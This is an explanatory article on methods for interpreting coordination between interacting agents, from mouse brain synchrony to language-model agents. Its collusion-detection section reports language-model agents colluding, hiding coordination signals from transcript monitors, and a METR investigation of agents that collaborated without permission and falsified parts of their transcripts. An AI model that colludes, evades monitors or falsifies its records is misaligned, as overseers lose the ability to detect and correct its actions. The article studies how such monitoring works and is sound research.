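The private part can still depend on the other agent. Suppose A records its position as −1 when it is left of a doorway, 0 when it is in the doorway and 1 when it is right of it, while B records only A's distance from the doorway, as 0 or 1. If A is on the left as often as on the right, the covariance between the two values is zero, even though A's value completely determines B's.

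The difference between two agents' activations can also be informative. In *A unifying mechanism governing inter-brain neural relationship during social interactions*, Zhang, Rose and Yartsev (2022) found that the activity of two bats' brains varied together slowly, while the difference between them fluctuated fast. Subtracting one network's activations from another's makes sense only if their units correspond, as they do when agents share weights. But the activations of such agents will correlate anyway whenever the agents see similar things.

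### The common-cause problem

Two agents' activations can be correlated even if the agents have no contact. *Brain Waves Synchronize when People Interact*, in *Scientific American*, raises this concern about human brains, whose synchrony may just mean that two people are seeing or hearing the same thing.

Imagine two agents in separate rooms, each watching the same flickering light. One activation in each agent follows the light, with some noise:

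x = s + e  and  y = s + f

Here s is the light's signal, and e and f are noise. All three are independent and have the same variance, σ². Because x and y share only s, their covariance is σ², while each has a variance of 2σ². Their correlation is therefore σ² / 2σ² = 0.5, even though the agents have never interacted.

Researchers usually check for interaction by shuffling partners, pairing A from one episode with B from another. If the light flickered differently in the two episodes, the shuffled pair has nothing in common and the correlation falls to 0. A researcher who compared 0.5 with 0 might wrongly conclude that the agents were interacting. If both episodes used the same sequence of flickers, the shuffled pair would still correlate at 0.5, so the comparison would show no sign of interaction.

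To see what this implies for agents that do interact, add a term c for activity that arises from a particular meeting between them:

x = s + c + e  and  y = s + c + f

Suppose c is independent of everything else and changes from one episode to the next even when the light does not. Shuffling partners between episodes with the same light then removes c but keeps s, so

original correlation − same-signal correlation = var(c) / [var(s) + var(c) + var(e)]

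The difference isolates the part that depends on the agents having met. With equal variances, the results are:

| Pairs compared | Agents that never interact | Agents that interact |
|---|---|---|
| Original partners | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Shuffled, different signals | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled, same signal | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Original minus same-signal | 0 | 0.33 |

The control is easier to run in a simulator than in a laboratory. The researcher fixes everything the agents don't cause, such as the layout, the starting positions and the timing of the light, and runs many episodes in which only the agents' random choices differ. If the policies are deterministic, these episodes will be identical and shuffling them will change nothing, so the researcher has to introduce variation, perhaps by giving each agent a private goal.

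The control can also miss a real influence. Suppose only A can see the light, A always goes to the door it points to, and B takes the other door after watching A. Once the light is fixed, A does the same thing in every episode, so B's activations match A's equally well from any episode in the same set. The difference is zero even though B depends entirely on A. A zero difference is therefore inconclusive, though a positive one is good evidence of interaction if nothing external could vary. Replacing A, or patching its hidden state, would reveal the dependence.

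Experiments on animals show how hard it is to hold the signal fixed. *Meso-Py*, a study that imaged the cortex of two mice at once, reports an average correlation of 0.19 between their brains while they interacted and about zero before and after. Shuffling partners across trials within the interaction phase reduced the correlation to 0.02. All the trials followed the same phases, so the timetable alone can't explain the 0.19. However, the shuffle also removed any correlation caused by events particular to one trial, such as a noise that both mice heard. The correlation did not rise in control mice whose fluorescence doesn't depend on neural activity, so movement or an optical artefact is an unlikely explanation.

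### Mice and artificial agents

In 2025, a team led by Weizhe Hong and Jonathan Kao compared interacting mice with interacting artificial agents in the *Nature* paper *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*. They recorded neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, as the mice interacted. They then divided each animal's activity into a shared subspace, synchronised with the partner's, and a unique subspace specific to that animal. UCLA Health's summary, *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, reports that inhibitory neurons had a significantly larger shared subspace than excitatory ones.

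The team trained artificial agents to interact socially and applied the same analysis to their networks during social and non-social tasks. Shared activity emerged as the agents learned to interact. When the team selectively disrupted the shared components, the agents' social behaviour fell substantially. UCLA Health describes this as direct evidence that synchronised patterns "causally drive social interactions".

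The disruption is stronger evidence than correlation, because it shows that the agents use the activity in question. It doesn't show that the synchrony itself causes coordination. In the two-door game with a visible light, both agents' hidden states follow the light. Setting that part of B's hidden state to its average leaves B unable to tell which door to take, and B collides in half the rounds, even though B has never responded to A. An ablation removes both the information in the shared activity and its match with the partner's activity, and losing the information is enough to disrupt coordination.

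We can separate the two by replacing the shared part instead of removing it. The researcher takes B's shared activity from another round in which the light pointed the same way:

h′ = h + P(h_donor − h)

This preserves all of B's information about the light but breaks its link to what A did in this round. The table shows the collision rates we should expect. In the watching pair, the light is on but irrelevant.

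| B's shared activity | Both follow the light | B watches A |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Set to its average | 50% | 50% |
| From a round with a different light | 100% | 50% |
| From a round with the same light | 0% | 50% |

Only the last row distinguishes interacting pairs from pairs with a common cause without relying on the size of an effect. As with any ablation, the researcher needs a control, which here is to disrupt an equal amount of private activity.

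According to UCLA Health, the team found that the shared activity comes from each individual representing the other's distinctive actions, and doesn't simply reflect coordinated behaviour. If that holds for the artificial agents too, they resemble the watching pair more than the light followers. However, the summary doesn't describe the agents' task or the control ablations, and without those details the causal claim is only as strong as the argument above allows.

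In companion work by the same senior researchers, Kao and Hong and their colleagues trained mice, and then artificial agents, to coordinate their actions for shared rewards. The agents learned to wait for their partners, much as the mice did. BioTechniques' *When it comes to cooperation, biology and AI share similarities* reports that cooperation dropped dramatically when the researchers disrupted units related to cooperation. This is evidence about what each network needs in order to cooperate, and it doesn't require activity in the two networks to match.

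### Synchrony between language models

Language models allow a different kind of test, because two models in conversation influence each other only through text that the researcher can read. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, had pairs of models play characters with separate goals in negotiations, arguments and everyday encounters. They tested six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, in 21 pairings, on 450 scenarios of up to eight turns. They recorded the model's hidden state just before each reply, at the last word or word fragment of its prompt.

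They then trained a linear map, with a constant and a small penalty on large weights, to predict one model's hidden state from the other's. They kept each conversation wholly in the training set or wholly in the test set. For every layer l of model A, they took the layer m of model B that it predicted best, counted negative scores as zero, and averaged:

SyncR²(A→B) = (1/L) Σ_l max(0, max_m R²(l→m))

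L is the number of layers in A, and R² is the map's score on new conversations. The final score averages both directions.

The study includes two good controls. In one, a passive copy of A read the same background and conversation but received no instruction to reply. Its hidden states predicted B's significantly less well than the active A's did. In the other, the researchers paired A's state with B's state one or more turns later, and the score fell sharply. A topic or character profile that stays the same throughout a conversation can't explain that drop, because it would still be there a turn later.

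Neither control rules out a common cause that changes from turn to turn, such as the conversation itself. Both models read nearly the same text, and the newest messages matter most to what comes next. The passive reader doesn't fully control for this. The active A is about to write a message that B will then read, so its hidden state probably already contains much of that message, while the passive A has no message to prepare. The active A should therefore predict B better even if B only reads.

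That would still be a path from A to B, but an ordinary one through the text. A stricter version of the experiment would have A write its reply but show B a different one, written by another copy of A at the same point in the same conversation. If A's state predicts B's only when B reads A's own words, the link depends on those words. If it predicts B's state equally well in both cases, the shared history is enough to explain the link.

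Zhang and colleagues also found that pairs with higher synchrony performed better socially, even after they controlled for the models' ability to follow instructions and handle long contexts. The 21 pairings are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because they involve only six models and each model appears in several pairings. Only 15 pairings can be between different models, so the other six must pair a model with itself. One unusually capable model could raise the synchrony and the performance of all its pairs. The evidence would be more convincing if changing the synchrony within a given pair changed how well that pair did.

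### Combining probe scores to detect collusion

Sometimes a researcher wants to know only whether some agents are working together against the rest. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) train a probe to give each language-model agent a collusion score, then combine the scores for the whole group. Detection is difficult because nobody knows beforehand which agents are colluding, and a group of n agents has 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible subgroups of two or more, or 11 for a group of four.

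A simple model shows why the choice of combination matters. Suppose honest agents' scores average 0 and colluders' scores average 2, both with a normal spread of standard deviation 1. For a suspected subgroup G, the evidence for collusion relative to honest behaviour is the likelihood ratio

Λ_G = exp(2 × sum of the scores in G − 2 × number of agents in G)

One rule scores a group by the largest ratio among its subgroups, and another by the average over all of them. A cruder rule uses only the highest individual score. Scores of 1.8, 1.7, 0 and 0 give a largest ratio of e³, or about 20, while scores of 2.6, 0.1, 0 and 0 give only e^1.4, or about 4. The highest-score rule ranks the second group higher, and could be better if collusion usually showed up strongly in a single agent. Rose and colleagues know of no rule that is best for every group size and strength of signal, and no single rule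 performed best across their tasks.

The researchers trained the probes on 50 committee discussions from 17 fields. In the experiments, groups of four agents included two instructed to collude, and control groups had none. In the team's earlier tests on one model, all the methods reached an area under the ROC curve of 1.00 on committee discussions from fields left out of training. The best method reached 0.84 on six new kinds of task, such as reviewing code and framing news stories.

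The later work tested four open-weight models. On a card game in which the colluders concealed their signals, the best method for each model scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Language models that read the transcripts could not distinguish the colluding games from the honest ones unless they had seen examples of the kind of signal involved. Claude Sonnet, given examples from the probes' training data, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs. The probes therefore detected something that wasn't obvious from the transcripts. But the best method for each model was chosen after the results were known, and someone monitoring real agents would have to choose in advance.

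The agents in these experiments hadn't trained together and colluded because they had been told to. The instruction is a common cause. It appears in both colluders' prompts, so a probe could detect it in each agent separately, without any relation between their activations. The researchers read the activations after the initial prompt and again at the end. Comparing the two readings would be useful, because a score that is already high after the prompt can't reflect anything the agents said to each other later. Another check would be to give one agent the instruction and pair it only with honest agents. If its score stays the same, the probe is detecting the instruction.

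Their working definition of collusion doesn't settle the matter either. They suggest that an ideal definition would require an agent to stop colluding if someone removed the messages that led it to collude. This is often impossible to test, so they count agents as colluding if the agents communicate and then take harmful actions that correlate with the communication.

The probes were also tested on other researchers' environments, where agents colluded without being told to. In one of these environments, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes, so a monitor that reads transcripts would find little evidence of it. The probes transferred only partially, which suggests that activations differ somewhat between agents told to collude and agents that start colluding on their own.

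Policies that learned together from reward differ even more, because they have no instruction to detect and years of joint training may have built their coordination into the weights, for example by giving each of two agents a fixed role. The approach could apply to them if the researcher replaced the label "colluding" with something measurable, such as whether an agent is playing with its original partner or with one from another training run. It is still an open question whether probes would find a general sign of coordination in such policies or only the habits of one team.

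Investigators of real incidents may not have activations to work with. In 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR examined how a large number of OpenAI agents had collaborated without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists two main sources of data: more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. Internal activations are not on the list. The investigators could still reconstruct who had organised the work and what reasons agents gave for joining in, because language models write so much down. But the records missed a small part of the activity, and agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined. A team of policies that output only movements would have left no messages or reasoning,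 so anyone investigating it later would need the activations, or the weights and enough of the observations to recompute them.

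## Readable policies and contribution scores as alternatives

With the methods described so far, researchers try to work out what a finished policy does. They can instead train a policy that is easier to read, or settle for a score of how much each agent contributes.

The best argument for a readable policy is that its explanation is part of the policy. If an agent has to choose its action using only a short list of named quantities, researchers don't need to search its activations for them afterwards, and can intervene simply by changing one. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) add in *Escaping Local Views* that explanations fitted after training are approximations and may misdescribe the policy.

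The best argument for analysing a finished policy is that it is the policy people want to understand. Training a readable policy produces a different one, which can replace the original but can't explain it, because the two may coordinate differently even if they earn the same reward. In one of the kitchens described below, separate training runs of the same method produced some cooks who depended on each other and others who worked apart.

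### Concept bottleneck policies

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts from its input, then uses only those concepts to produce its output. To grade arthritis from a scan, for example, it might first estimate the spacing of the knee joint and the presence of bone spurs. Grupen, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, applied this design to agents that learn together. It works as follows:

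1. The researchers choose the concepts, such as the partner's position or whether it is carrying soup. During training, the simulator supplies their true values c.
2. One part of the agent's network estimates the concepts from the observation: ĉ = f(o).
3. Another part chooses the action from those estimates alone: π(a | ĉ).
4. Training rewards good actions and penalises wrong estimates together.

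The combined loss is

L = L_RL + λ Σ_j L_j(c_j, ĉ_j)

Here L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, L_j is the error on concept j, and λ sets how much accurate concepts matter compared with reward. After training, the agent no longer needs the true concept values.

This makes some failures easy to diagnose. Grupen suggests in his later dissertation that if two agents collide, their concept estimates may show which one misjudged the other's position. But both parts of the network are still ordinary neural networks. The estimates show what information is available when the agent chooses an action, and someone would still have to read the weights to learn how the agent forms or combines them.

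### What changing the concepts revealed

Grupen and colleagues report that their readable policies earned as much reward as ordinary ones in the tasks they tried. The dissertation describes ten policies trained to cook together in a kitchen with ingredients and tools on both sides, so the cooks could cooperate or work alone. Grupen replaced all of each cook's estimates about its teammate and measured the change in reward over 100 episodes, repeating the test with five random seeds.

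Under one policy, one cook took tomatoes to the pot while the other carried dishes and delivered soup. Replacing the teammate concepts made the reward collapse. Under another policy, the cooks worked on opposite sides of the kitchen, and the same change did not lower the reward.

Grupen concludes that agents are not explicitly coordinating if their reward doesn't drop in this test. That holds for coordination by watching a partner, but the two-door agents, which coordinate through fixed roles, would also keep their reward. The cooks on opposite sides might also have learned a convention about who takes which side. Pairing cooks from different training runs would show whether they had.

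He then replaced the teammate concepts one at a time, and only the teammate's orientation made a difference. An unnatural replacement value could have caused the drop by itself, so he also tried orientations that occur in normal play and got consistent results. When he trained new policies without orientation among their concepts, they relied mainly on whether the teammate had soup. He takes this as a sign that such agents depend on narrow, specialised conventions.

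The orientation result is good evidence that those cooks used orientation, but weaker evidence that they used nothing else, because two other concepts may each make up for the loss of the other. Replacing concepts in pairs would test for this.

Grupen used a similar test to find lazy agents, replacing each agent's concepts about itself. When both cooks contributed, the team's reward fell sharply. When one cook never moved, replacing its concepts changed nothing. When only one cook was productive but both shared a workspace, the reward fell slightly, perhaps because the idle cook wandered into its partner's way. A hard-working cook could also look lazy if its partner took over its work during the test, so the test should replay the partner's actions.

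In Capture the Flag, the same approach suggested that the two red agents had different roles. Changing one agent's concepts reduced its reward only if those concepts described the agent itself, the attacking blue agent or the red flag, so Grupen identified it as a defender. The other red agent relied on concepts about both flags and all the other players, which fits an attacker.

### Information that leaks around the names

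A concept estimate can carry information about things other than the concept. Suppose an agent has the concept "partner is at the left door" but no concept for the light. When the partner is at the left door, the network could output 0.99 if the light points left and 0.98 if it points right. Both estimates round to 1, the correct value, so the concept appears perfectly accurate, but the part of the policy that chooses the action can detect the difference and follow the light.

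Training does little to prevent this. With the usual logarithmic loss, an estimate of 0.99 gives a loss of −ln(0.99) ≈ 0.010, and one of 0.98 gives about 0.020. Grupen set λ to 0.1 in the kitchen, which would reduce the extra penalty to about 0.001. Training would therefore favor the leak if following the light raised the reward by more than that.

Researchers call this concept leakage. It makes the result about soup harder to interpret, because an estimate of whether the teammate has soup could also contain information about the teammate's orientation.

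To detect a leak, a researcher can take two rounds in which the partner is at the left door but the light differs, and copy the estimate from one into the other. The named concept has the same true value in both, so the action shouldn't change. If it does, the estimate contains information beyond the named concept. Copying an estimate avoids the unfamiliar inputs that rounding every estimate to 0 or 1 could create.

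### Concepts without labels

Simulators can label a partner's position, but many useful concepts have no obvious label. Sun and colleagues therefore let the agents learn their own concepts and name them afterwards.

Each agent first summarises its history in a recurrent network. From this summary it fills 16 concept slots. Every slot has one list of numbers for "present" and one for "absent", and the network mixes the two according to an estimated probability p:

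c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

Another network combines all the agents' slots into a description of the whole situation, and training teaches it to reconstruct the true state from that description. The agent uses the description to weight each slot and each pair of slots, then estimates the value of its actions from the weighted total. Training also requires the slots to reconstruct the agent's own observation, which ties them to things in the game.

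The researchers don't have to write a list of concepts, and their agents matched or beat the rival methods in StarCraft battles and a foraging game. The agents won over 90% of battles on one of the hardest StarCraft maps.

In the foraging game, the agents earned similar returns whether they could see 2, 4 or 8 squares, while a rival method did much worse at 2 and 4. However, the network that describes the whole situation combines every agent's concepts during play as well as in training. The agents are in effect sharing what they see, so each one's own range of vision should matter less. This also means that the method explains a team that communicates rather than one whose members act separately.

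To name the slots, Sun and colleagues measured how strongly each slot affected the reconstruction of each feature, such as a particular enemy, and matched each feature to a different slot. They then fixed one slot at a time as "absent" or "present" in battles between three friendly units and five enemies. The unmodified team won all ten of its battles. These are some of the results:

| Name given to the slot | Wins in 10 when "absent" | Wins in 10 when "present" |
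|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Agent's own state | 0 | 6 |
| Enemy 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Movement direction | 1 | 7 |
| Enemy 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Teammate 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Teammate 2 | 9 | 9 |

The slots for enemies 1 and 3 clearly matter. In one recorded battle, activity in the slot for enemy 1 also fell as that enemy moved away and dropped sharply when it died, which supports the slot's label. The teammate slots had no clear effect, since a team that wins 90% of its battles would win ten in a row 35% of the time. Perhaps these agents coordinate mainly by reacting to the same enemies, as the light followers react to the same light.

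Other explanations are possible. The matching gives every feature its own slot even if the association is weak, and five of the 16 slots have no name, so information about teammates could be in any of those five. It could also remain in the teammate slots, because the network computes both the "present" and the "absent" numbers from the agent's history, and fixing p only selects between them.

The concept slots also leave plenty of room for information to leak. Each slot holds 16 numbers, so an agent's concepts take up 256 numbers, four times as many as the 64-number summary they come from. The weighted total is a bottleneck of 16 numbers, but it mixes all the slots together.

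### Splitting a team's reward

For some purposes it is enough to know how much each agent contributes. Suppose two agents earn 10 together and 0 alone. If A joins first, it adds 0 and B then adds 10. If B joins first, the amounts are reversed. Averaging over both orders gives each agent 5, which is its Shapley value. For a team of n agents, the general formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

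Here S is any group that doesn't include agent i, v(S) is what that group earns, and the fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly that group is present when i arrives.

Shapley values measure how much each agent contributes, but they don't show how the agents coordinate, or whether they do. If two agents earn 10 together, each has a Shapley value of 5 whether they would each earn 5 alone or nothing alone. Working together adds nothing in the first case and accounts for the entire reward in the second.

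The scores also depend on how an agent's absence is defined. In the two-door game, suppose a random mover replaces the absent agent. Each agent in the fixed-role pair and both light-following pairs then scores 0.25, half of the improvement from 50% success to 100%. In the watching pair, B gets the full 0.5 and A gets 0, because A already moves at random. If an absent agent stands still instead, no agent succeeds without a partner, and every agent in all four pairs gets 0.5.

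Some training methods build a division of reward into the estimate of the team's value. In the simplest, called VDN, the team's value is the sum of the agents' own estimates, so there is no term for any group. QMIX combines the estimates in a more flexible network, but people can't easily read which agents matter together. A model can also have a separate term for each group:

Q_team = b₀ + b₁Q₁ + b₂Q₂ + b₁₂Q₁Q₂ + …

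This would distinguish the two pairs above, because only the pair that depends on working together needs a group term. However, the number of possible groups grows quickly, from 31 for five agents to 1,023 for ten, counting single agents as groups.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, avoid listing the groups by using continued fractions:

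1 / (w₁·Q + 1 / (w₂·Q + …))

Q is the list of all the agents' estimates, and each w is a list of weights. Expanding such a fraction gives products of the agents' estimates, and adding levels allows products that include more agents. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents. Two levels did better than one on two StarCraft maps. On a harder map, performance peaked at six levels and then fell, which the researchers attribute to fitting accidental patterns.

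In one battle of five marines against six, Xu and colleagues' model gave weights of 3.884 and 3.339 to two pairs of agents that were attacking the same enemy. An agent that had retreated with low health got 0.552, and they conclude that it was not contributing. But they also say that it retreated to avoid early elimination, which may be the most useful thing a damaged unit can do, so a low weight could mean either a sensible retreat or idleness.

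The size of a weight is also partly arbitrary. If training had made agent 3's estimates ten times as large and their weights a tenth as large, the team's value and every agent's actions would be the same. A more serious limitation is that the combined value, like a central critic, is used only in training. Each agent acts on its own network's estimates, so the weights show how training assigned credit but not what any agent is responding to.

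### What an attention map measures

Attention maps come from inside the network that chooses the actions, so they seem closer to an explanation. An attention layer updates each item with a weighted average of information from other items, and the map shows the weights. In *Interpretability for Conditional Coordinated Behavior in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Motokawa and Sugawara (2023) trained eight agents to collect objects on a grid and used attention maps to interpret how the agents' coordination varied with the situation.

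A weight measures how much of one item goes into the average, not how much that item affects the action. Suppose an agent gives weight 0.9 to a number that is always 1, and weight 0.1 to a number that is either 0 or 10. The average is then 0.9 or 1.9. If the agent acts whenever the average exceeds 1.4, its choice depends entirely on the number with the smaller weight.

Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Graph Policies*, applied attention to the possible actions of all the agents. In their simplest task, each of six agents has a private number between 0 and 1. The two agents with the highest numbers must act and the others must not. If each agent simply acts when its number is above 2/3, exactly two agents act with probability

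15 × (1/3)² × (2/3)⁴ ≈ 33%

Agents with the attention network succeeded 95.7% of the time because the network passes information from every agent's observation to the others before they choose an action. Removing the links between agents reduced success to about the level of agents acting independently. This shows that the links are clearly necessary, but not what information they carry.

The attention map, averaged over its parts, mostly linked each agent's option to act with the other agents' options to act. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as the network tracking how many agents are likely to act. However, the network computes these links from the private numbers and the available options before any agent has chosen, so it might just be comparing the numbers.

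An intervention can test whether an agent compares its number with the others'. Suppose its number is 0.7 and the others have 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, so it ranks second and should act. The researcher changes the 0.6 to 0.8, but only in the information that reaches this agent. If the agent compares numbers, it should now hold back, because it ranks third. Changing the 0.6 to 0.65 should make no difference.

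To test whether a particular attention weight matters, the researcher would set it to zero in the trained network, redistribute its original value among the remaining weights, and repeat the first change. If the agent now acts despite the 0.8, the link carried the information it needed. As a control, the researcher should cut other links with similar weights. Because the network has two attention layers, the number may also reach the agent through a third agent, so cutting one link may not block it.

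Small differences in these maps need particular caution. Sun and colleagues calculate a similar score for how much each agent depends on its teammates. In one battle, an agent's score for one of its two teammates rose to 0.541 while the agent supported that teammate from a distance. An even split would be 0.5, so without an intervention, the increase is slight evidence that the agent changed its strategy.

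### When a cheaper explanation is enough

Measured against the six claims an explanation of coordination may make, these outputs support less than their labels suggest.

| Output | What it shows by itself | What would support a stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Named concept estimates | The network holds information about the partner | Changing an estimate changes the action as predicted, and leak tests find nothing else |
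| Slots named after training | A slot is associated with some feature of the game | Replacing the slot's entire contents has a specific effect |
| Shapley values | How much the team gains from an agent, given a chosen replacement | Swapping partners between training runs |
| Weights in a value model | How the training method divides the team's estimated value | Interventions on the agents' own networks |
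| Attention weights | Information can pass between two agents | Changing that information, or cutting the link, changes the action |

None of these methods identifies the computation that connects a partner's behaviour to the agent's action, but many practical questions can be answered without it. Shapley values are enough to divide credit if the replacement for an absent agent makes sense. Replacing an agent with one that does nothing and checking whether the team's reward falls may be enough to tell whether the agent is idle, and this test needs no access to the network. Concept estimates can show which of two colliding agents had lost track of the other. Any of these outputs can also help a researcher decide which agents to examine more closely.

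Readable policies and contribution scores are not enough to predict what a team will do with new partners, or to show that one agent is tracking another's intentions. They are also misleading when they describe a substitute instead of the policy in use. Suppose a researcher trains a decision tree, a list of readable if-then rules, to copy an agent that walks through a building. In each episode of 100 steps, the agent spends 3 steps coordinating with its partner at a doorway. A tree that copies all the ordinary walking but gets every doorway step wrong still agrees with the agent 97% of the time. Its rules would be easy to read but would explain nothing about the coordination. Scoring the tree on the doorway steps alone would reveal the failure.
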